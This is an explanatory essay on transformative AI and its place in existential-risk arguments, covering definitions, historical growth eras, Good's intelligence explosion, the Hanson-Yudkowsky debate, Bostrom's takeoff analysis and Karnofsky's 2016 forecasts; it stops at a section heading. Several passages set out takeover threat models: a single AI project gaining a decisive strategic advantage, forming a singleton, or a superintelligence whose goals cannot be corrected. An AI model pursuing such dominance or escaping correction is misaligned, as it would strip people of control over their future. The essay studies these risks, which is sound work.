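# Transformative AI in arguments about existential and catastrophic risk

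## Transformative AI, catastrophe and existential risk: the terms

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or more significant than either. Holden Karnofsky defined the term this way in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), while he was leading Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. The term caught on among people who think that AI could cause a worldwide disaster. They use it together with several similar-sounding terms that have different meanings: artificial general intelligence, superintelligence, global catastrophic risk and existential risk.

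### Ability and effect

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks humans can. Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it, is an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest. Both terms refer to abilities, which could in principle be established by testing a system in isolation. Such a test could not establish that an AI is transformative, because that term refers to its effect on the world. Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, draw the same distinction, and their examples of what transformative AI would affect include the global economy, state power and international security.

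An AI could be transformative without having general ability. Karnofsky imagined systems that read the scientific literature, generate hypotheses and design experiments, and so speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did. Such a system might still be useless at running a school or settling a quarrel between neighbours.

An AI system can also be very capable without having much effect, as has already happened. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program that Google's DeepMind laboratory built to play the board game Go, beat the top professional Lee Sedol in four games out of five. The result mattered to Go players and AI researchers, but the rest of the economy went on as before. Generality would not guarantee a large effect either. An AGI would transform nothing while it cost more to run than the people it could replace, or while its makers kept it in the laboratory.

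In practice, definitions based on abilities and definitions based on effects overlap a little. Karnofsky added a more detailed definition of transformative AI that is partly based on abilities, and he expected that an AGI or a superintelligence would probably count as transformative. Some people in the AI industry have also started to define AGI by its effects. *AGI*, a short guide from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, records one definition based on $100 billion in profits and another based on 10% growth in world output. The distinction still matters when reading forecasts. A date for AGI is not the same as a date for transformative AI, because the effects of AGI also depend on cost, regulation and diffusion (the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and daily life).

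### Catastrophe and existential catastrophe

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, from which recovery may still be possible. According to Baum's (2009) review, *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008) puts the threshold at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. The Black Death far exceeded that threshold. According to *global catastrophic risks*, an entry in Effective Altruism Concepts' online glossary, the plague killed roughly 15% of all people then alive but did no obvious damage to humanity's long-term prospects.

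Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) gives the definition that most later writers start from, a risk that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for desirable development. The paper classifies risks by scope and severity. Scope runs from a single person, through a region and the whole living population, to all or almost all future generations. Severity runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic reduction in the quality of life. Existential risks are crushing in severity and affect nearly everyone who will ever live.

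An existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. Bostrom described four kinds, of which extinction is the most familiar. In "permanent stagnation", humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which he defined as a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. One of his examples is a stable global regime that permanently blocks further technological change, though its subjects might live long and fairly comfortable lives. He thought that rapid social and technological change made this threat look less imminent. In a "flawed realization", humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that irreversibly wastes most of the value it could have had, for instance because machines without consciousness have replaced conscious beings. In "subsequent ruination", humanity makes a good start at technological maturity, but things later go permanently wrong.

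Bostrom acknowledged a difficulty with the idea of flawed realization. Saying that a future wastes most of its value requires a view about what is valuable, so the concept of existential risk is partly evaluative. Two people could agree on every fact about a future in which machines have taken over from humans and still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe.

Not everyone uses the broad definition. The *Domestic Security* title of the U.S. Code, under an act Congress passed in 2022, defines existential risk as only the potential for human extinction, which would exclude the stagnant world regime. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), which Bostrom directed, conceded in a technical report that it is sometimes better to talk about extinction risk, because everyone understands it. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) thought it "not completely clear" what the notion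 amounts to and considered, among other questions, whether to define it by a loss of potential or a loss of expected value. The terms are even more muddled in public debate about AI. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) complained that people use "catastrophic" and "existential" inconsistently, and sometimes as synonyms.

The distinction between catastrophic and existential risk matters more if extinction would be much worse than a catastrophe that some people survive. Bostrom borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Parfit held that the difference between the two wars is far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only extinction also removes all the generations that could have followed. He believed that most people see it the other way round. Bostrom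 calculated that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length are still to come. Cutting the risk of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is then worth a hundred million lives in expectation. The calculation depends on assumptions that he stated, chiefly that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs.

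Reasoning of this kind unites much of the AI-risk community, the researchers, funders and writers who treat catastrophe from advanced AI as a leading priority. Many of them have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and to longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. Their early institutions include the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005 and which has since closed, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. The community has been close-knit. Karnofsky described the technical advisers with whom he talked most about AI before writing his 2016 post, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, as close friends he had met through effective altruism and the charity evaluator GiveWell. Amodei and Olah later co-founded the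 AI company Anthropic. Effective Altruism Concepts, in *existential risks*, mentions the objections to the long-run arithmetic that people owe more to those already alive, and that the risks are too unlikely and too poorly understood for work on them to be good value. People can reject the arithmetic and still want to prevent extinction because they do not want to die. In May 2023, prominent AI academics and company executives signed a statement, quoted by METR, that set the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

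### The two revolutions

The agricultural revolution, or Neolithic revolution, was the move from hunting and gathering to growing crops and keeping animals. It began a little under 12,000 years ago, after the last Ice Age, and happened independently in several parts of the world. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* (Wells and Stock, 2020) dates the emergence of villages and urban settlements in the Levant, China, India and West Africa to between 12,000 and 5,000 years ago. Stored surpluses, cities and social hierarchies came with farming or after it.

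The domestication of cereals took about 2,000 to 3,000 years in both Western Asia and China, ending around 7500–7000 BC in Western Asia and around 4500–4000 BC in China, according to *Between domestication and civilization* (2019). Archaeologists still disagree about how long the earliest stages lasted and whether anyone intended them. In *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025) write that opinion over the past decade has been moving towards the view that domestication was a drawn-out process that people did not consciously direct.

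The transition to farming was also not plainly good for the people who went through it. Populations grew, mainly because women had children at shorter intervals, while many skeletal signs of health got worse. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, studied the skeletons of 407 adults from Central and Southeast Europe and found stunted growth, followed by a gradual recovery over some 6,000 years. But *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023) cites a growing body of research in which farmers and foragers in many regions differed much less.

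The industrial revolution began in Britain around 1760 and had reached continental Europe and the United States by about 1840. Machines took over textile production, steam engines supplied power, iron output rose, and work moved into factories. Eighty years is short compared with the millennia that farming took, but the change each year was modest. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate that English productivity did not grow at all before 1600. It then grew by 2% a decade until 1800, and by 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860, which is about half a percent a year, or 28% over the half-century. Much of the faster growth in output came from the declining importance of land in production, and less from faster productivity growth. They add that real wages stagnated through the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries because a rapidly growing population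 held them down.

### Large, fast, irreversible, harmful

Someone who compares AI with these revolutions may be claiming that the change will be large, that it will be fast, that no one will be able to undo it, or that it will do harm. People often make several of these claims at once without noticing. None of them implies any of the others, as a few cases show.

| Change | Large | Fast | Irreversible | Harmful |
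|---|---|---|---|---|
| The adoption of farming | yes | no | yes | in part |
| Sweden's overnight switch to driving on the right, 1967 | no | yes | no | no |
| A sudden collapse of world civilisation, with later recovery (imagined) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The discovery that germs cause disease | yes | no | yes | no |
| The death of a small language over several generations | no | no | yes | yes |

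Pick any two columns, in either order, and some row has a "yes" in one and a "no" in the other.

A few of these entries need defending. The imagined collapse counts as reversible because Bostrom expected that civilisation would eventually be able to rebuild, even after a global nuclear war. The deaths would be permanent, but irreversibility in this argument refers to the condition of the world as a whole. Farming counts as irreversible partly on the evidence of Gillis, Dal Corso and colleagues (2025), who write in *Unravelling domestication* that millennia of herding and increasingly intensive agriculture have changed natural environments beyond recovery. The industrial revolution was extremely fast compared with the Neolithic but slow compared with an election cycle, so "as fast as the industrial revolution" could alarm one listener and reassure another. Harm depends on which people and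 which period one considers, since farming stunted the growth of the first farmers in much of Europe but later fed cities.

The definition of transformative AI requires only that the change be large. Karnofsky suggested that AI might transform the economy "possibly quickly" and credited the agricultural and industrial revolutions with "fundamental, permanent changes in the nature of civilization", but he included neither speed nor permanence in the definition, and he left the dangers of AI for a later post. An existential catastrophe, by contrast, must be large, harmful and irreversible, though it can be slow. A civilisation that slid into permanent stagnation over three centuries would have suffered one.

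So an argument from transformative AI to existential catastrophe needs separate reasons to expect harm and irreversibility. The usual reason is speed. If a change comes fast, people have less time to notice and correct mistakes, which makes harm both more likely and harder to undo. This link is plausible, but it is an empirical claim, and a slow change does not guarantee correction either. Early farmers had thousands of years to reconsider, and if the drawn-out account of domestication is right, they may never have known there was anything to decide.

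## Before 2016: intelligence explosions and eras of growth

The idea that AI could change the world too fast for people to correct their mistakes is older than the term "transformative AI". It came from two separate lines of thought. One was that AI could improve AI, making progress faster and faster in a feedback process called an intelligence explosion. The other was that economic growth had sped up enormously at least twice in history and might do so again.

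### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon overtake human abilities, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) lists this prediction among the forerunners of present worries about AI. The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on early computers. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he told an IBM audience that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. He thought it might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on what the machines did, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

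The best-known version is a single paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It goes in five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
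5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first three steps are hard to fault, since the third follows from the definition, but the fourth needs another premise. Suppose that the first machine designs a successor ten points better than itself on some scale, that successor designs one only five points better, the next gain is two and a half points, and so on. Every machine improves on the last, but the total gain never passes twenty points. An explosion requires gains that don't shrink like this. The philosopher David Chalmers called the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky,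 2013) treats this as the central open question about Good's argument. Even if the thesis is true, it doesn't settle how fast intelligence would grow, because each generation might take much longer to design than the one before.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times more to match a human baby, and a little more to match the baby Newton. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it for a larger and cheaper design. There would then be giant strides every month in medicine and in solving other pressing problems. Good accepted that machine intelligence might have a limit, but he thought it "odds on" that it had none. He guessed that the date would be 1978.

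Good concluded that the change would be fast. His proviso that the machine be docile implies, less openly, that the outcome could be permanent. Once machines are far cleverer than people, people can keep control only if the machines help them, so nobody may be able to correct a mistake in the first machine's aims. Good nevertheless opened the 1965 paper by declaring that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He put its value at perhaps a "megakeynes", a million times what the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth to the world, but added that he was uncertain whether that value would be positive or negative.

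### Bostrom's paper of 2002

Good had no general name for the bad outcome. Bostrom named it "existential risk" in a 2002 paper, *Existential Risks: Analyzing Human Extinction Scenarios and Related Hazards*. Under both this definition and his later one, a loss of potential short of extinction counted only if it was permanent.

Bostrom's reason for this condition was that people cannot handle existential risks by trial and error, as they learned to handle poisonous foods, epidemics, earthquakes and industrial accidents, because after the first failure nobody would be left to learn from it or in a position to use the lesson. Such risks therefore call for foresight, including action against dangers that have never occurred. Bostrom thought that even the two world wars had not determined the long-term fate of the species. A definition based on the number of deaths would have put them in the same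 class as extinction, and would have left out the permanent world regime.

Bostrom listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the possible causes of extinction. In his example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it kills that person by turning all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device. The machine is not docile in Good's sense, and its makers have no chance to correct their mistake.

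### Hanson's eras of growth

The economic argument does not depend on machines that are more intelligent than people. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised in 2000), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, looked for the simplest curve that would fit estimates of world output over two million years. Most of the estimates came from the economic historian Brad De Long. Earlier researchers had studied population over such long periods, but according to Open Philanthropy, Hanson was the first to study output.

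He described history as a few long eras, each with its own steady growth rate and therefore a fixed doubling time, the number of years in which output doubles. For comparison, he added an era before humans, in which he measured growth by the size of the largest animal brains.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era | Doublings during the era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – | about 16 |
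| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 246 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 144 times | more than 9.2 |

Dividing each era's doubling time in years by the next era's gives the speed-ups, about 246 (224,000 ÷ 909) and 144 (909 ÷ 6.3). If another era followed with a similar speed-up, the doubling time would fall from 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, to 1.3 weeks (dividing by 246) or 2.3 weeks (dividing by 144). An economy that doubled every 2.3 weeks would be nearly seven million times larger after a year. In the later literature on explosive growth, the threshold is often 30% a year, or doubling in just over two and a half years.

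The figure of 6.3 years looks odd, because Hanson put the actual doubling time of the world economy at about 15 years. He explained this by saying that the industrial revolution was not over. In his model, the new mode of growth would account for more than half of output only from about 2020, and growth would keep speeding up through 2020 and beyond. Growth has not sped up in this way, and world output has grown by an average of between 3% and 4% a year since 2000, which doubles it about every twenty years.

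In 2008, Hanson gave rounder numbers to a wider audience in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He listed doubling times of 250,000, 900 and 15 years, with speed-ups of about 250 and 60 times. He wrote that the next doubling time would be between a week and a month, but his figures imply about three weeks to three months (15 years divided by 250 and by 60). A range of a week to a month fits an industrial doubling time of about six years, as in the earlier paper.

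These arguments rest on very few cases. Hanson's series has 54 data points, but the forecast depends on the number of jumps between eras, and human history has only two. Counting the step from animal brains to human foragers makes three, but that step compares brain size with economic output. The oldest figures are also weak. De Long inferred early output from population, and Hanson relied on two population estimates for everything before 10,000 BC. In a blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson called the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor". A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had built his own mathematical growth model, doubted that elaborate mathematics could be more enlightening than verbal argument when the data were so bad.

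Hanson's alternatives show how much the forecast depends on the choice of curve. The figures in the table come from a formula that combines the output of an old mode, *x*, with that of a new one, *y*, as (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a). A large value of *a* makes the switch between modes sharp, and a small positive value makes it gradual. Hanson estimated 2.4 for farming, which competed with foraging for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which helped farming and drew on the workers it released. He could fit history almost as well with a simple sum of four steadily growing terms, which had an average error of 1.8%, against 1.7% for his preferred formula. With the simple sum, the next doubling time could be anything from about 18 days to four years. He also tested both methods on data that stopped in 1900. World output grew 37-fold over the following century, while the simple sum predicted 35-fold growth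 and his preferred formula 22-fold.

The date of the next jump is even more uncertain. If the industrial era lasted for as many doublings of output as foraging or farming had, it should have ended in 1976 or 1996. If it lasted for as many as the era of brain growth, it would end in 2072. Hanson wrote that it would be foolish either to expect every pattern to continue or to ignore the patterns. In 2008 he gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before.

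Each transition in this account was sudden in the sense that it took much less time than output had needed to double in the era before it. Farming spread over a few millennia, whereas foragers' output had taken a quarter of a million years to double. A similarly sudden transition out of the industrial era would take less than 15 years. Hanson calculated that if it were as gradual as the industrial revolution, output would be doubling annually within three years of the first noticeable change, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

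Hanson thought that machine intelligence was the most likely cause of faster growth. Farming, mining, energy and transport each make up only a small part of a rich economy, so a breakthrough in one of them could not raise growth across the whole economy. Wages make up about two-thirds of income, so machines that could do most human mental work would affect almost everything. Growth would then speed up because firms could make new workers much faster than people can raise and educate children, the cost of those workers would fall as quickly as the cost of computing, and a bigger economy would spend more on improving computers. Hanson expected the first such machines to be emulations, which are computer models made from detailed scans of individual human brains. They would not need to be smarter than the people they copied. If machines could do every job, he expected human wages to fall below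 what people can live on, while owners of land and businesses became very rich. But he thought that robots that were well integrated into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate anyone.

Hanson's paper reached the people who later wrote about transformative AI. Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, called it the main attempt he knew of to explore whether an even faster mode of growth might follow.

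### One project or the whole economy

The two lines of thought met in late 2008, when Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky in a long exchange of blog posts, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute aimed to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, according to *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues.

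Hanson began by saying that he and Yudkowsky seemed to agree that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. They disagreed about whether a single hand-coded AI would change suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1%, and he took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

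Hanson imagined UberTool, a company whose tools are good at improving one another. It keeps the improvements secret until its costs are low enough for it to suddenly dominate most industries. The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team produced the mouse and a working hypertext system, and its 1968 demonstration of them astonished the profession. But by the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding, and the team broke up. Hanson explained that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users. He also argued that knowledge leaks. Farmers and industrialists could copy their neighbours, so no single group had taken everything, and Hanson expected that to remain true.

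Yudkowsky replied that the same human brain was behind all these examples. People had invented writing, science and computers, but had never been able to use them to redesign the brain itself. An AI that could rewrite its own code would remove that restriction. He therefore refused to extend Hanson's curves past the arrival of such an AI, just as he would not extend Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, past the point where something other than human engineers did the work. If the engineers thought a million times faster, progress ought to speed up, regardless of the earlier trend. He did not offer a doubling time of his own, and thought that on a problem this new one could hope only for loose, qualitative conclusions drawn from the underlying causes.

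Hanson objected that Yudkowsky was asking people to prefer a new and untested theory to well-established ideas about innovation. The objection is partly fair, but Yudkowsky's point about causes weakens any forecast drawn from two or three past transitions. It gives much less support to his other claim, that one project would leave everyone else behind. A world in which AI improves AI could easily have a doubling time shorter than one month while hundreds of firms bought, copied and stole each other's methods. The speed of the change is a separate question from how few people control it, and Engelbart's failure is evidence mainly about control.

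Yudkowsky later tried to put the disagreement on a common scale. He borrowed the multiplication factor *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor leads to. For AI, *k* is the return on reinvesting gains in intelligence to produce further gains. If *k* is below one, progress fizzles out. If it is slightly above one, the economy speeds up gradually as AI takes over more of the work, a view he attributed to Hanson, who had not confirmed it. If it is well above one and the gains feed back quickly, a single AI may pull far ahead.

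The delay in the feedback matters as much as the size of *k*. In the first man-made reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. A few of the neutrons came out late. If they had all come out immediately, with the same *k*, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that had to wait for new chip factories would resemble the slow case, while one that could improve its own software would be closer to the fast one. Yudkowsky did not think anyone yet knew enough to calculate *k* for AI.

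### Superintelligence and the decisive lead

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) drew on both lines of thought. It begins with the eras of growth, which Bostrom used only to make another great acceleration seem believable, and the rest of the book owes more to Good. The *Superintelligence Reading Group*'s online guide to the opening chapter points out that nobody has an uncontroversial explanation of why growth jumped on those two occasions and at no other time.

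Bostrom gave the name "takeoff" to the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He analysed it with a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The equation is true by definition, so the conclusions depend on the assumptions about these two terms. Suppose the AI does most of the work of improving itself, a stage Bostrom called the crossover, and its effort is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows by the same amount each year. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence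 rises, growth can be faster than exponential. Bostrom expected recalcitrance to be low, partly because a new AI could quickly read what humanity had already written and could run on more hardware. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one.

*Superintelligence 6*, the guide to this chapter, calls the case for a fast takeoff weak. AI developers would probably use cheap hardware and the contents of the internet on the way to human level, leaving no sudden gain for later. This happened with large language models, which learned from much of the public internet long before they could do most skilled work. The guide also uses Google to show how far most projects are from the crossover. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working time on searches, a search engine that is 10% faster saves 0.05% of their working time, so the company makes its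 next improvement only 1.0005 times as fast.

Bostrom thought a fast takeoff was dangerous because it could give one project a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. The length of the takeoff matters because rivals usually start later than the leader. A project six months ahead would complete a week-long takeoff before the second project began its own, but in a thirty-year takeoff the second project would stay close behind throughout.

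A project that used its advantage could form what Bostrom called a singleton, a single power at the top of the world order with no rival able to challenge it. States and companies that make bad decisions normally lose ground to others, but nobody could replace a singleton, so the effects of its decisions could be permanent. Whether this would be a catastrophe depends on the singleton's goals. Good had hoped for a single machine, under United Nations control, because he feared that several might come into conflict. Bostrom worried that people would have to get the machine's goals right before the takeoff, since they might be unable to change them later.

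Readers debated the idea of a decisive advantage in the discussion below Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the guide to Bostrom's next chapter. One suggested that the United States had held such an advantage just after 1945, when only it had atomic bombs. Another doubted it, since the Soviet Union had survived the loss of most of its manufacturing capacity and much of its army in 1941 and 1942. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, a small group inside it would have found that hard. By one estimate in the discussion, a small AI project with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that even this would give the project only a modest share of world output, and that after a 1,000-fold rise it would still be smaller than the world's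 militaries. He thought a state was more likely to seize a dominant AI company's assets by force than the company was to seize everyone else's. Christiano, who later argued for a slow takeoff, agreed with Bostrom that a very rapid jump in ability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies.

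## 2016–2017: Open Philanthropy defines AI by the size of its effects

Karnofsky first heard the arguments about superintelligent machines in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, and for years he did not think they justified a grant. He accepted that extremely powerful AI was possible and that it might not share human aims. But hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the Singularity Institute's case, and he took this to mean that strong counterarguments existed, even if he did not know them. Most of the institute's supporters he met also told him that, with so much at stake, donors should prefer it to every other charity even if it had almost no chance of succeeding. Both he and the institute rejected that argument.

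Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* explains why Karnofsky's view changed. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI. Most of their colleagues seemed to have no particular answer to the institute's worries, either because they had not taken an interest or because they feared looking unserious if they did. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but it received a good deal of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that matching machines' aims to human values was a problem. By early 2015 he had concluded that the experts whose silence had reassured him did not exist, because no academic field covered the subject.

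Karnofsky now took the risk seriously, but "superintelligence" and "AGI" did not suit a funder who wanted to know how much the world would change. In May 2016 he published two posts, one defining transformative AI and one arguing that Open Philanthropy should make its risks a priority. The new term probably succeeded partly because of the money behind it, since his team went on to grant billions of dollars across all its causes. The term also let people discuss how much AI might matter without first agreeing on what sort of mind a machine would have.

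### The detailed definition

Karnofsky admitted that the rough definition, a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, left a great deal of room for judgement. So he added a longer one, under which AI is transformative if it fits at least one of three descriptions:

1. AI systems can do everything that human scientists would need to do, without human help, to develop some other technology, and people eventually credit that technology as the main driver of a transition on the scale of the two revolutions.
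2. AI systems can do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of the world's wages, or both. They can do them without human help and at roughly the cost of employing people.
3. Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology built around AI becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

The description of paid work concerns only ability and cost. AI could fit it even if laws or customers kept people in their jobs and the economy went on much as before. The description also covers only the tasks people were paid to do in 2016, not new kinds of work they take up later. AI could therefore meet it while most people still worked, just as the descendants of farm workers found other jobs after machinery took over most farm work.

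Karnofsky wrote that neither definition strictly implied the other, though he thought that anything meeting the longer one would quite likely meet the rough one. AI that makes human scientists vastly more productive but cannot do "unaided" research might meet only the rough definition, by bringing about a new industrial revolution. He included the word "unaided" to separate the systems he had in mind from those of 2016, and he allowed that people and machines working together might make faster progress than machines alone.

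Karnofsky gave two reasons for including AI that outdoes people in only a few fields. First, its benefits and dangers might differ from those of a superintelligence and still deserve attention. Second, his forecast depended on there being many routes to transformative AI, some of which would not require copying most of what a human brain does.

The second reason holds partly because a broad category is at least as likely to come about as any narrower category inside it. A funder who doubts that anyone will build a superintelligence soon can therefore still expect transformative AI. But the broad category also includes machines that are much less dangerous.

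### A chance of one in ten

Karnofsky judged a cause partly by its importance, meaning how many people it affects and how deeply. As part of Open Philanthropy's "hits-based giving", he also asked what the greatest imaginable impact was, even if it was unlikely. In American policy, the most ambitious reforms he had considered might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. For AI, he started instead with the most significant developments in history and asked whether any foreseeable development could compare. He thought most of the causes he worked on could not lead to anything comparable.

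Karnofsky also listed other developments that might change the world as much as AI. Some were advances, such as a much better ability to modify the human body and brain, extremely cheap clean energy, radically improved manufacturing, and social science good enough to redesign how people live. Others were pandemics, extreme climate change, and dramatic shifts in geopolitics or values. With a few exceptions, chiefly pandemics, he doubted that these were much more likely than transformative AI over the following 20 years. He argued that AI research was moving quickly, that researchers had a plausible idea of how a few more breakthroughs could extend it, and that nobody could name an obstacle that would clearly stop them. AI could also speed up progress on almost everything else on the list.

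He forecast at least a 10% chance that someone would develop transformative AI by 2036. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support a figure that high, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%.

He gave surveys little weight. In the one he found most useful, AI researchers gave the year by which they saw a 10% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", defined as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, but he suspected that most of them had answered without much thought. He put more weight on recent results in deep learning, a general method of fitting very complex models to data. In a standard test of image recognition, the best program's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, lower than a trained human's 5.1%. Deep learning also did well at recognising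 speech and playing Go. He thought there was a real possibility that deep learning, perhaps with one to three more breakthroughs of similar breadth, would outdo people in enough fields to be transformative.

Karnofsky's other main support came from his technical advisers. They and three other early-career researchers were making a list of kinds of reasoning that people could manage and machines could not. The list did not look especially long, and none of the problems clearly needed decades of trial and error. Together, the group's opinions suggested a chance of 10% or more. As a check, Karnofsky compared this figure with his other forecasts for the next 20 years. He gave no more than a 5% chance each to meat grown from stem cells becoming competitive with ordinary meat and to a broad and extremely effective cancer drug.

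Readers could not check much of this. Karnofsky said that his view came from a large number of undocumented conversations and that he did not expect the post to convince outsiders. He also worried about an echo chamber. The second post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, describes his attempt to get outside it. Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers for a conversation, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and had talked to 25 of them. Most seemed broadly supportive, but most had not thought much about the risks, and a few prominent people who might have been strong sceptics declined to talk. A poll like this could reveal a devastating objection that everybody in the field knew, but it could not do much to confirm the 10% estimate.

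### What the forecast is worth to a funder

Karnofsky's case was one of expected value, in which a funder multiplies the size of an outcome by its probability. The following example uses invented numbers, apart from the 10% and the 1%. Suppose that a health charity can save a life for $5,000, so that $25 million saves 5,000 lives. A funder could instead spend the $25 million on reducing the risks of transformative AI. Suppose there is a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives within 20 years, a 5% chance that it then causes a disaster that kills a billion people, and that the grant removes one thousandth of that danger. The expected number of lives saved is

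0.10 × 0.05 × 0.001 × 1,000,000,000 = 5,000

and the two uses of the money come out equal. Changing one number at a time gives very different answers.

| Illustrative case | Transformative AI within 20 years | Disaster, if it arrives | Danger removed | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 5% | 0.1% | 5,000 | $5,000 |
| Only the lower forecast is right | 1% | 5% | 0.1% | 500 | $50,000 |
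| The technology is easier to control | 10% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 500 | $50,000 |
| The grant achieves more | 10% | 5% | 1% | 50,000 | $500 |
| The grant achieves nothing | 10% | 5% | 0 | 0 | – |

A funder who counts future generations gets much larger numbers. If the disaster were extinction, and it prevented the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's calculation, the starting case would save 50 billion lives in expectation. Even a one-in-ten-million chance of transformative AI would then beat the health charity. Karnofsky did not want to argue this way because he had long opposed "Pascal's mugging", reasoning in which a huge payoff justifies acting on a tiny probability that nobody can really estimate. He therefore needed a probability large enough for him to distinguish from other probabilities, and he believed that 10% was large enough. This is why the forecast takes up most of the post, even though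 the post is presented as being about a definition.

Karnofsky's greatest worry was whether work on AI could reduce the danger. He wrote that transformative AI might well be more than 100 years away, and that work on the risks of so distant a technology "could easily be futile". He changed his mind partly because a 20-year horizon made present research more likely to remain relevant, and because researchers could name technical problems to work on now. He also thought that philanthropy takes a long time to produce results, so a development that might be 20 years away was already urgent. He judged the field neglected because few of the many people working on AI were trying to reduce its risks. If he had thought the chance of transformative AI by 2036 negligible, he would still have made AI a focus area, but with a lower priority.

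### From a large change to a catastrophe

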